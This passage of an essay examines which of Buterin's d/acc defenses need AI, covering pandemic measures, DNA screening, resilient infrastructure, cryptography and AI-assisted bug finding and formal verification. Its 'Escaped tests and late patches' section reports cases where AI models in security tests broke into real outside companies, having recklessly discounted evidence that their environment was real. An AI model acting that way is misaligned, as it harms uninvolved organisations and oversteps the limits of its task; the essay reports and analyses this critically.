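Masks need no AI, but they only help if people wear them. They work at close range, where room filters are weakest, and Buterin includes them for when other approaches fail. In a randomized trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh during the Covid pandemic, a campaign with free masks raised the share of people wearing them properly from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. This figure measures the campaign's effect on whole villages, so it is weak evidence of how well a mask protects someone who always wears one.

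Tests could make masks less of a burden by telling people when they need them. In his 2042 story, Buterin imagines a pocket device that detects a new virus from a single breath or after 15 minutes in a room. The device needs only a software update, which is ready a day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence.

Today's technology is far from this. Sun and colleagues note that cheap sensors exist for some indoor pollutants but not for viruses. They collected each sample over a week, drawing in about 30 cubic meters of air, and then analyzed it in a laboratory. In 15 minutes, the same sampler would take in 45 liters, less than a six-hundredth as much. A pocket tester would have to draw air much faster or detect much smaller amounts of virus.

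Breath is also difficult to test. *Evaluating modes of influenza transmission (EMIT-2)* reports on five people with influenza who spent time in a hotel room with healthy volunteers. Researchers found the virus's genetic material in only 44% of the samples of fine particles that the sick people exhaled. The positive samples contained 79 to 8,900 copies per 30 minutes of breathing, or about 0.2 to 20 copies per breath at 15 breaths a minute, so even a perfect test of one breath would often detect nothing. However, none of the 11 volunteers became infected, so a test that misses people who exhale very little virus might still catch those most likely to spread it.

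A software update also may not be enough to detect a new virus, because many tests use molecules made to recognize a particular virus and may need new chemicals. A device that read genetic sequences directly could be updated with software alone, but it would have to be cheap and small.

AI can help design molecules for detecting pathogens. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that capture a pathogen so that a test can detect it, and says that several groups have made proteins that bind to influenza or to the virus that causes Covid. The AI is used in a laboratory before anyone builds the test, so the finished device need not contain any AI.

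Until virus sensors exist, people can use carbon dioxide as a rough guide to how much of a room's air others have already breathed out. In Buterin's story, the AI assistant uses both carbon dioxide readings and virus testers to choose safe restaurants. But Sun and colleagues found no association between carbon dioxide and high viral exposure in the classrooms they studied. Those classrooms all held similar numbers of children, so the readings might be more useful for comparing a packed bar with an airy café. Still, better sensors would probably improve the assistant's advice more than a smarter AI would.

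### Early warning from sewage and the news

For many diseases, infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. A few samples can therefore cover a whole city without anyone taking a test. Laboratories can look for known pathogens, or they can sequence all the genetic material in a sample and search it for anything suspicious. Looking for known pathogens is cheaper and more sensitive, but it can miss a new one.

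In 2022, health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there had developed paralysis, and they offered extra vaccine doses to children aged one to nine. They detected the virus with laboratory tests and ordinary sequence analysis. AI could help more with broad sequencing, where the hard part is recognizing a dangerous sequence that is not in any database.

AI is more central to EPIWATCH, Buterin's example of using public data to find epidemics. Researchers at the University of New South Wales built it to scan news and other public reports in many languages for signs of unusual illness. People could not read all of these reports, and simple keyword searches would return too many irrelevant results. Language models suit this work well because they can translate a local news story, judge whether it describes a real cluster of illness, and combine it with other reports.

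Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, a warning that comes ten days sooner lets people respond when there are a tenth as many cases. But if a system raises alarms easily, most of them will be false. Suppose it examines 1,000 clusters of unexplained illness a year, and one of them is the start of a pandemic. If the system detects 99% of real threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless clusters, it will raise about ten false alarms for every true one.

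These numbers are invented, but false alarms are a familiar problem. In the winter of 2012–13, Google Flu Trends, which used people's web searches to estimate influenza, reported about twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the official figure. Buterin gives no figures for how often EPIWATCH has been right. Someone also has to follow up an alert with laboratory tests, and AI can't make up for local officials who won't report the results or a government that hides an outbreak from its own press.

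### A vaccine within a month

Buterin's most ambitious biological goal is to make a vaccine widely available within a month of the start of a pandemic. The vaccine would be open-source, so anyone could inspect and copy the recipe, and local facilities could make it. People could take it by nebulizer or nasal spray.

He names two groups working toward this, both of which have received money from Balvi, a fund for open-source pandemic defenses. RaDVaC, a group of scientists formed in 2020, published a recipe for a nasal Covid vaccine. Some members tried it on themselves, but the group did not run a controlled trial to test whether it prevented disease. PopVax, an Indian company, develops mRNA vaccines. These give the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus so that the immune system learns to recognize it. PopVax uses computational protein design to choose what the cells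 make.

AI could help design vaccine proteins that give stronger protection or work against several variants of a virus. But design was a quick step in developing the Covid vaccines. Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and British regulators authorized the first mRNA vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December. Even if AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved two days out of nearly eleven months.

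Reaching one month would require faster testing, manufacturing and approval. Regulators could approve a general vaccine platform in advance and require less evidence when a manufacturer changes only the part that targets a new virus, as they already do for annual influenza vaccines. This would be riskier for a new disease than for influenza, which doctors have decades of experience with. Local production would also create many more places where a batch could be contaminated or too weak. An open recipe lets outsiders check the design, but somebody still has to test each facility's output.

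### The 2042 pandemic in numbers

In Buterin's hypothetical pandemic, about 60% of people put on a mask when their tester detects the virus in the air and stay home when they test positive. He says that this, combined with heavy air filtering, reduces transmission enough for the disease to disappear.

The missing numbers can be filled in for illustration. The *reproduction number* is the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows when it is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose that it starts at 3 and that clean air halves it to 1.5. Suppose also that the 60% of people who follow the protocol each cut the transmission they cause by 70%. This reduces total transmission by 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, so the new reproduction number is

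1.5 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.87

The outbreak shrinks, and no step in the calculation needs AI. The calculation leaves out both the vaccine and the assistant that recommends restaurants, though the assistant might help its cautious owner avoid infection.

The result is fragile, though, as changing one assumption at a time makes clear.

| Assumption changed | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
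| Clean air cuts transmission by 30% instead of 50% | 1.22 |
| Clean air cuts transmission by 75% | 0.44 |
| 42% of people follow the protocol instead of 60% | 1.06 |
| The protocol cuts a person's transmission by 35% instead of 70% | 1.19 |
| The disease starts with a reproduction number of 6 | 1.74 |

The range for clean air comes from *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped*, a summary of research by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, which estimates that germicidal ultraviolet light can reduce airborne spread by 30 to 75%. The outbreak keeps growing at the low end of that range, or if only 42% of people cooperate, the level of mask-wearing that the campaign in Bangladesh achieved. The tests matter as well, because a person whose tester misses the virus has no reason to put on a mask or stay home.

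Even with a reproduction number of 0.87, the pandemic would not vanish in the two months Buterin describes. If each round of infection takes five days, 12 rounds fit in that time, and new cases fall by about 81%. The disease would disappear that quickly from a large city only if its reproduction number were much lower or the vaccine arrived in time to help.

The calculation also shows why partial measures are worth combining. Without clean air, more than 95% of people would have to follow the protocol to stop the spread, but with it, 48% would be enough. Clean air is especially useful because it keeps working when people are tired of being careful.

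### Screening orders for DNA

All the defenses described so far work after a pathogen has begun to spread. Screening aims to keep people from making one, and AI contributes to both the threat and the protection.

Biologists often order custom DNA from companies that synthesize it. Most large suppliers check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with a database of known dangerous ones. As *Beyond sequence similarity* explains, software flags an order if its closest match is a sequence of concern and clears it otherwise. This method sometimes flags harmless genes from dangerous organisms. More seriously, it can clear a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble anything in the database.

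AI tools for protein design make this weakness more important, because they can produce proteins that may work like a natural one but have a quite different sequence. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, who included researchers from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and biosecurity groups, tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025). They used openly available AI software to redesign proteins of concern, then ran the results through the screening tools that suppliers use. The tools could not detect the redesigned sequences reliably, and thousands got through.

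The team then worked with the developers to update the tools. On average, an updated tool detected 97% of the redesigned sequences that were most likely, according to computer predictions, to keep their original function. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the figure depends on how accurate those predictions are.

This is one of the best examples of d/acc in practice. Researchers used a new technology to find a weakness before they knew of anyone exploiting it, and they had a fix in place before they published. But their approach was less open than Buterin usually prefers. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the most sensitive data and vets people who request access.

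A fix helps only when suppliers screen their orders. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that screening has been largely voluntary for decades and that smaller suppliers still screened inconsistently in 2024. That year, the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a tougher version of this rule, which was still pending in March 2026. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would extend the requirement to private buyers and sellers. The European Union is considering a similar law, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, while Britain has only voluntary guidance.

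American rules could reach well beyond the country's borders. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30 to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. They also warn that strict rules may favor large companies, which can more easily afford to follow them.

DNA screening fits d/acc's goal of defense better than its goal of decentralization. It works because a limited number of companies make DNA from digital designs, and they can refuse customers. Free software can reduce this concentration somewhat. *Closing the implementation gap* describes an open-source screening program from IBBIS that any supplier can run, so small companies need not depend on large ones. But someone still has to decide which sequences are dangerous and which customers are legitimate. If people could make DNA at home without any checks,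 screening would offer little protection.

### Food, power and supplies

Resilient infrastructure needs AI even less than biological defense does. Buterin wants people to live comfortably while depending less on long international supply chains. In practice, this means things like stored food, local farms and workshops, spare parts, wells and generators. The main obstacles are cost and the difficulty of persuading anyone to pay for equipment they may never use.

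Complete self-sufficiency would be a mistake in most places, because a region that grows all its own food goes hungry after a bad local harvest. Relying entirely on imports is also risky, since trade can stop. If each source fails in 5% of years and the failures are independent, a region that can live on either one is in trouble in only 0.25% of years. Stored food is useful too, because a disaster such as a nuclear war could hit both sources at once. Buterin allows for living "semi-independently" of supply chains, which is usually the more sensible goal.

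Solar panels and batteries are his best example of a technology that works well in good times and bad. However, most rooftop systems shut down when the grid fails, to avoid electrocuting people repairing the lines. To keep power during an outage, a home needs a battery or special equipment that lets it disconnect from the grid and run by itself.

The supply of panels is also far from decentralized, since China has more than 80% of the world's capacity at each main stage of manufacturing. But panels produce power for decades, so if China stopped exporting them, other countries would struggle to build more solar power but would keep what they had. A country that lost its gas imports would have only its stored gas to fall back on.

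AI can forecast sunshine and electricity demand, or help a grid operator decide when to charge large batteries. This saves money, but a household battery needs only a simple controller to keep the lights on. Too much reliance on AI could make infrastructure less resilient. If a farm's machines need a model in a distant data center, they stop when the connection fails, so a less capable program that runs on the machines themselves is better for resilience.

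Buterin also includes settlements on other planets, because a self-sufficient colony could survive a disaster on Earth. Such a colony is a very distant prospect. The International Space Station now recovers about 98% of its crew's water, but it still depends on deliveries of food and equipment. When eight people sealed themselves inside the Biosphere 2 complex in Arizona for two years from 1991, the oxygen level fell from about 21% to 14%, and the operators had to pump in more.

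Lessons from such attempts may be useful sooner than any colony. Better recycling of water and air would help a remote town or a shelter, and Buterin suggests that such techniques may make life on Earth more resilient even if the colonies prove unviable for now. He also concedes that even Mars might not be safe from a hostile superintelligence, the danger that worries him most.

### Starlink and the problem of one owner

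Satellite internet has the clearest record in a real emergency of any part of this infrastructure. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a cyberattack disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. Terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, began to arrive within days. A terminal needs only power and a view of the sky, so people could get online where the fighting had destroyed cables and phone towers. Thousands of small satellites are also much harder to disable than a few large ones. Starlink relies heavily on automation, including software that steers satellites away from collisions, but not on general AI models.

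In Buterin's terms, Starlink greatly helped the defender, but it also gave one company power over a country's wartime communications. Musk has said that he refused an emergency request to switch on coverage as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, because Ukraine plainly intended to attack the Russian fleet there and he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Someone who thinks this decision was prudent can still object to Musk having the power to make it. Accidental failures are also a danger. In July 2025, a software failure took Starlink offline worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front.

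Buterin warns in the same essay about "weaponized interdependence", in which whoever runs a central point in a network uses it to spy on people or shut them out. Starlink is such a point, but Ukraine was much better off with it than without it, since the immediate alternative was often no connection. The better remedy is to add other networks, such as the rival OneWeb satellites, buried cables and local radio links, and to buy equipment that can switch between them. This costs more than relying on the best provider, and the rivals are smaller, but each additional network makes it less likely that a cyberattack, a software fault or one person's decision will cut a country off.

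## Which computer security defenses depend on AI?

Most of the computer security defenses that Buterin listed in 2023 work without AI. AI has greatly changed two other defenses: finding and repairing flaws in software, and proving mathematically that software is correct. It has also begun to threaten the cryptography that much of d/acc depends on.

### Protections that need no AI

Buterin shared the common view among security professionals that computer security is terrible, but he thought people underrated how much it had improved. Anyone able to hack users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of that money had not been stolen in over a decade. This is good evidence that strong protection is possible, though people with large holdings guard them more carefully than most people guard their email.

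Many phones contain a secure chip, a small separate computer that stores secret keys. The phone's main operating system can ask the chip to sign a payment with a key but can't read the key. A hacker who takes over the phone may be able to misuse the key for a while but can't copy it and use it elsewhere.

*Sandboxing* means running a program with access only to what it needs. A web page can't open arbitrary files on your computer, so people became safer as applications moved into the browser. Hardened operating systems take the idea further. QubesOS runs different activities in separate virtual computers, so a malicious email attachment can't easily reach your bank account. Buterin found it harder to use than GrapheneOS, a hardened system for phones. Sandboxing is especially valuable because it limits the damage from undiscovered flaws.

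Hardware login keys protect people from fake websites. When you log in, the site sends a new random number, and the key signs it together with the site's address. If the site is fake, the signature contains the wrong address and the real site rejects it. You don't have to notice the trick, so the key works equally well against a phishing message written by AI. In 2018, Google said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring these keys.

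Without good defenses, people tend to rely on large companies and give up privacy. Spam has made it very hard to start a new email provider, and many websites block people who use privacy services. In *Future Imperfect*, the economist David Friedman predicted a compromise in which surveillance of the physical world increases while cryptography keeps online life private. Buterin had great hope for that future, but by 2023 he thought it was far from guaranteed.

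### Proving something without revealing it

Blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs are Buterin's main tools for sustaining that hope. A blockchain lets people hold money or keep records without an operator who could freeze an account or rewrite its history. It also makes spam expensive if each message or account carries a small fee. If an owner loses the key to a "social recovery" wallet, a group of people they have chosen can restore access together.

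Buterin's example of a zero-knowledge proof uses a passport. A modern passport has a chip containing the holder's name, nationality and date of birth, along with a digital signature that only the issuing country can make and anyone can check. One way to use it for an anonymous online vote would be as follows:

1. The voter's phone reads the chip and checks the country's signature.
2. The phone combines data from the passport with the name of the vote to compute a code. The same passport always gives the same code in this vote but a different code in any other.
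3. The phone produces a proof that it followed these steps with a genuine passport from the right country, without revealing which one.
4. The website checks the proof and accepts the vote if the code has not appeared before.

It may seem impossible to prove such a thing without showing the passport. A simpler proof, devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, shows how it can work. Alice has a secret number x and has published y = g^x, where g is a number everyone knows. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number. To prove that she knows x, Alice picks a random number r and sends t = g^r. The person checking replies with a random number c. Alice then sends s = r + cx, and the checker tests whether

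g^s = t × y^c

Both sides of the test equal g^(r + cx), so Alice passes. For example, if the prime is 23, g = 2 and x = 7, she publishes y = 13. If r = 5, she sends t = 9, and if the checker replies with c = 3, then s = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so she can send 26 − 22 = 4 instead, and both sides of the test equal 16.

Someone who doesn't know x can prepare an answer for only one value of c, so a cheat succeeds one time in 11 in this example and almost never with numbers of realistic size. The exchange reveals nothing about x, because anyone could invent a matching set of numbers by choosing c and s first and then working out t. It convinces the checker only because Alice had to commit to t before she saw c.

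The passport proof applies the same principle to a whole computer program. Buterin helped test this kind of technology through Zupass, an application that thousands of people used for tickets at an Ethereum conference in 2023. Residents of Zuzalu, a temporary community he organized that year, could use Zupass to vote anonymously. He also described a social media design in which moderators could penalize users without knowing who they were.

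Under these systems, a person with two passports may get two votes, and a thief may use someone else's passport. Buterin argues in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) that if each person can have only one account on a service, people lose the freedom to keep several separate identities, and a government or employer can pressure them to reveal the one they have. Zero-knowledge proofs don't need AI, but they become more useful as AI makes it cheaper to run thousands of convincing fake accounts.

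### Devices that people can check

A secure chip protects its owner only if it does what the manufacturer claims. In September 2025, Buterin argued in *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* that people rely on digital technology for their health, money and government, so they need to be able to check all of it, from the chip to the application. Openness means that anyone can inspect and reuse the design, and verifiability means that people can also confirm that a particular device follows it.

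The second condition is harder to meet. For software, several people can independently build the program from its published source code and check that they all get the same file. Hardware is harder to check because a factory could alter a chip invisibly. Inspectors can take random samples apart, and the engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has developed a way to use infrared light to photograph the inside of some chips without destroying them. Most people will never do these checks themselves, so they will have to trust that somebody independent does.

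The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows that security depends on the whole system. Hackers took about $1.5 billion after tampering with the web page that staff used to approve transfers. The blockchain worked as designed, but the staff saw one transaction on the screen and approved another. Better cryptography would not have prevented the theft, but a trustworthy device that clearly displayed what it was about to sign might have.

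Buterin accepted that open and verifiable devices may be slower or more expensive, and he wanted to start with uses where security matters more than performance. That tradeoff seems right for a voting machine or a device that stores keys, but few people would accept a much slower laptop for everything they do.

### Finding and repairing flaws

Engineers could find many software flaws automatically before they had language models. In *fuzzing*, a program feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes. A general-purpose language model can also read the code, suggest where the programmer made a mistake and write an input that should trigger it. If the software crashes, the flaw is real, and the model then writes a repair, rebuilds the software and checks that the input no longer crashes it and that the existing tests still pass.

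These checks filter out many of the model's mistakes, but not all. A repair may block one dangerous input but not others, or break a feature that no test covers. An experienced person still has to review changes to important software.

The American defense research agency DARPA used its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, to test whether AI systems could both find and repair software flaws. Systems built by seven teams worked without human help on 54 million lines of code in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws, or more than three-quarters, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and repaired 11 of them. The average task cost about $152.

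The teams agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use, which fits d/acc's preference for defenses that don't depend on one operator. But even in a contest that rewarded repairs, the systems didn't repair 11 of the planted flaws they found, and an attacker with the same tools would need only one of them for an attack.

General models improved quickly after the contest. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. The model was much worse at exploiting the flaws than at finding them. In several hundred attempts, it produced working attacks on only two, and these succeeded only because the testers had removed protections such as the browser's sandbox.

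Within weeks, that reassuring difference had mostly disappeared. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In another test on Firefox, the model produced 181 working attacks, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared its Mythos Preview model with about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but not with the public. Mozilla then fixed 271 flaws that the model found in a single version of Firefox.

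This gave defenders a head start, which greatly helped Firefox users. But one company decided who got it, and developers outside the program had to use weaker tools, including open-weight models. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were also still unrepaired when Anthropic announced it.

### Escaped tests and late patches

An AI system that searches for security weaknesses needs a test environment where its attacks can't harm real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.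 It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

These incidents show that an organization can harm strangers while trying to improve security. The simplest remedy is to cut the test environment off from the internet, which takes careful sandboxing rather than a better model. The incidents aren't a reason for defenders to give up on AI, because attackers will use it anyway.

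Even a perfect patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, about two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. Organizations are still too slow to install patches. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches estimated that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were known to exploit. The security company Mandiant put the average time between a patch and the first known attack at five days in 2023. The two companies studied different sets of flaws, but the gap between 55 days and five is large.

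AI may make delays in installing patches more dangerous. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch fixes, and a capable model can do that quickly. Automatic updates help with phones and browsers, but they are harder to use in hospitals and factories, where a bad update could stop a machine that people depend on. Some old devices no longer receive updates at all. Buterin's proposal to make the owners of hacked equipment liable would give them a stronger reason to replace such devices.

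### Proving that software is correct

A search for flaws can always miss some. *Formal verification* avoids this problem by proving mathematically that software meets a stated specification, with a computer checking the proof. If the proof holds, attackers can't find a flaw that violates the specification, however hard they search.

Suppose a programmer writes a function that moves coins between accounts, and specifies that the total number of coins must never change. The function reads both balances, subtracts the payment from one, adds it to the other and saves the results. A general model tries to prove that the function meets this specification, but cannot complete the case where the sender and the recipient are the same. If someone with 10 coins sends 3 to themselves, the function saves a balance of 7, then overwrites it with 13. Ordinary tests might not include this case, but a proof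 has to cover it. Once the model adds a rule for payments to oneself, it can finish the proof.

A separate program called a proof checker then checks every step against a few basic rules of logic. Lean, a widely used language for computer-checked mathematics, has a small proof checker at its core. The model can guess, make mistakes or even try to deceive, but the checker will reject a bad proof unless the checker has a flaw. This makes formal verification an unusually good use of a powerful AI that people don't fully trust.

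Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. In 2009, researchers finished verifying seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof ran to around 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. In a later DARPA program, professional attackers received full control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, but they could not reach the flight controls because seL4 kept the two separate.

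AI could sharply reduce the cost of formal verification. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make it mainstream, because language models can write proofs and because the code they produce needs stronger checks (cited in Willison 2025). Models have since become much better at mathematics. In December 2026, three US government agencies said that the newest models had solved some of the most complex open problems in the field.

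Buterin made AI-assisted verification a large part of his case in 2026. In May, he told people who thought AI bug finders would make secure code impossible that he was much more optimistic, largely because AI can also help prove code correct. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes his proposed design, which, like the helicopter's, has a verified core for whatever must not fail and sandboxes to contain the less important parts.

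Buterin hopes to extend proofs from a system's overall rules down to the low-level code that computers run. His first targets include the rules by which Ethereum's computers reach agreement and the programs that check zero-knowledge proofs, according to Particle.news' *Buterin Says AI-Assisted Formal Verification Could Be Software's Final Form*. In an interview on 4 November, he said AI could speed up work on Lean Ethereum, a planned upgrade unrelated to the Lean language. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Says AI Could Speed Upgrade Work* reports that he thought the work might have taken 20 years without AI, by the standards of five years earlier.

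That is a forecast by someone with a stake in the project. Faster proofs also don't remove the hardest problem, which is deciding what to prove. In the coin example, the specification didn't require that only an account's owner could spend from it. A function that let anyone empty any account would keep the total the same and pass the check. Even if a model writes both the specification and the proof, a person still has to check that the specification matches what people want.

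Researchers had formally proved security properties of the handshake that protects Wi-Fi connections, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could trick devices into reusing an old key. The proof was correct, but it did not cover when a device installs its key. Other attacks bypass the software's logic, for example by measuring how long a chip takes to do a calculation. Buterin himself has warned that proving one layer correct doesn't make the whole system safe.

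### When AI attacks the mathematics

A proof about wallet software normally starts from the assumption that nobody can forge the owner's signature. Formal verification can't yet remove that assumption, because nobody has proved that the underlying mathematical problems are hard. In Schnorr's example, anyone who can work out x from y can impersonate Alice. This is easy when the prime is 23, but after decades of trying, experts have published no practical way to do it on an ordinary computer with numbers of realistic size. Their failure is the main reason to trust the cryptography, and it is weaker evidence once AI can do mathematics that they could not.

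A large quantum computer, a machine that exploits quantum physics to solve certain problems quickly, would break most of the public-key cryptography now in use. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first *post-quantum* standards to replace that cryptography. The main ones rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given location is hard with only an awkward description of the grid. These standards use "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns make the cryptography faster but might also help an attacker.

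On 8 October 2026, Buterin warned that AI-assisted mathematics could uncover unknown weaknesses in this kind of cryptography. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reports that Buterin urged developers to prepare for problems in both older and quantum-resistant methods. He also told cryptocurrency holders not to rush to move money between wallets. This advice was sensible, since a new wallet often uses the same signature method as the old one, and people in a hurry are easy to scam.

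Less than two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography that one of its unreleased models had found. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's security but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

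In a joint statement on 2 December, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that American AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use." The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they called for faster upgrades. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a faster move to post-quantum cryptography the same day. British and Australian agencies also urged a faster move, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

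Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research. The companies are withholding their methods and have not named the affected systems.

Outside experts have tried to guess, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their comments. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the companies may have found an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a version of the problem in Schnorr's example. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was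 "broken", though cryptographers may use that word for an attack that is still impractical. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

| Mathematical basis | Where people use it | Public information in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring large numbers (RSA) | Websites, signed software, many passports | A large quantum computer would break it; nobody has confirmed whether the AI findings affect it |
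| Elliptic curves | Secure web connections, Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures | A large quantum computer would break it; Valsorda and Schneier point to it, without official confirmation |
| Structured lattices | The main post-quantum standards | Anthropic's model found a theoretical attack; NIST remains confident |
| Hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints | Some post-quantum signatures and zero-knowledge proofs | Nobody has announced a new weakness |

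A practical attack on elliptic curves would undermine several of d/acc's tools. Attackers could forge signatures and empty cryptocurrency wallets. They could also fake some zero-knowledge proofs, or forge a passport's signature and then generate a valid proof from it. Encrypted messages are also at risk because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already storing data in the hope of reading it later, and upgrading the encryption won't protect messages they have already copied.

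### Replacing the locks

Responding to this danger mostly takes ordinary engineering rather than AI. Organizations have to find every place where they use old cryptography, replace it and check that everything still works. AI can help search and rewrite the code, but the new cryptography doesn't need AI to run.

The timetable is now much shorter. An executive order in June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. According to Soghoian, NIST has since promised a faster schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

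A drawback of this advice is that it moves people toward lattice-based cryptography, which worried Buterin in October. One way to reduce the risk is to combine an old method with a new one, as major browsers already do when they set up a secure connection. An attacker then has to break both, though the same AI progress could weaken both. Signatures based on hash functions are another option and don't depend on lattices, but they take up much more space.

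Blockchains are especially hard to upgrade. A bank can replace its systems and issue customers new login keys, but on a blockchain many independent people have to agree on new rules, and each owner normally has to move their own money to a safer kind of account. Owners who have died or lost their keys can't do so. The community must then either leave those coins to thieves or freeze them, and freezing someone's property requires the kind of collective power that blockchains are supposed to avoid. Investors were already nervous, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged after the warnings.

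### Who learns of a weakness first?

The AI companies found these problems by attacking cryptography themselves, the way cryptographers have always tested it. But the NSA may soon restrict such research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, describes proposals to require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important findings first. The report's unnamed sources say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. It was not clear whether the proposals would become formal rules.

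There is a good case for some secrecy, because if a company published a practical attack tomorrow, criminals could use it long before most organizations had upgraded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it can benefit from a weakness it keeps secret. A long pause may also leave defenders worse off. One of the sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, while by some estimates Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian argued that foreign companies would carry on, because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math." Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

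For d/acc, this is a conflict between defense and decentralization. Software researchers partly solve it by reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fixed period, often 90 days. That would be too short for cryptography that takes years to replace. A longer deadline, with independent cryptographers informed from the start, would give defenders time to upgrade without letting one agency decide how long the flaw stays secret.

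## Which defenses against deception and manipulation depend on AI?

A computer can test whether a signature is genuine, but someone judging whether a post is misleading has to work out what it implies, find out what happened and decide whether any missing context matters. People who do this honestly can still disagree, so Buterin wants info defense to draw on many people's judgment.

Community Notes and pol.is make these judgments by looking for agreement among people who usually disagree. A single office of fact-checkers would reach few posts, people who distrust it would ignore its verdicts, and anyone who gained control of it could decide what counts as true. With a simple vote, the majority could use the system against everyone else. Finding agreement among people who usually disagree takes only ordinary statistics. AI has been used mainly to write, and by June 2026 it was producing more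 than half of the notes that X displayed.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Any contributor to Community Notes can propose a short note on a post, with a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then fits a model to all the ratings. The model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

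- μ is the general level of ratings across all users and notes.
- i_u is the user's generosity, which is high for someone who rates most notes helpful.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the note's own helpfulness, meaning the approval that the other terms can't explain.

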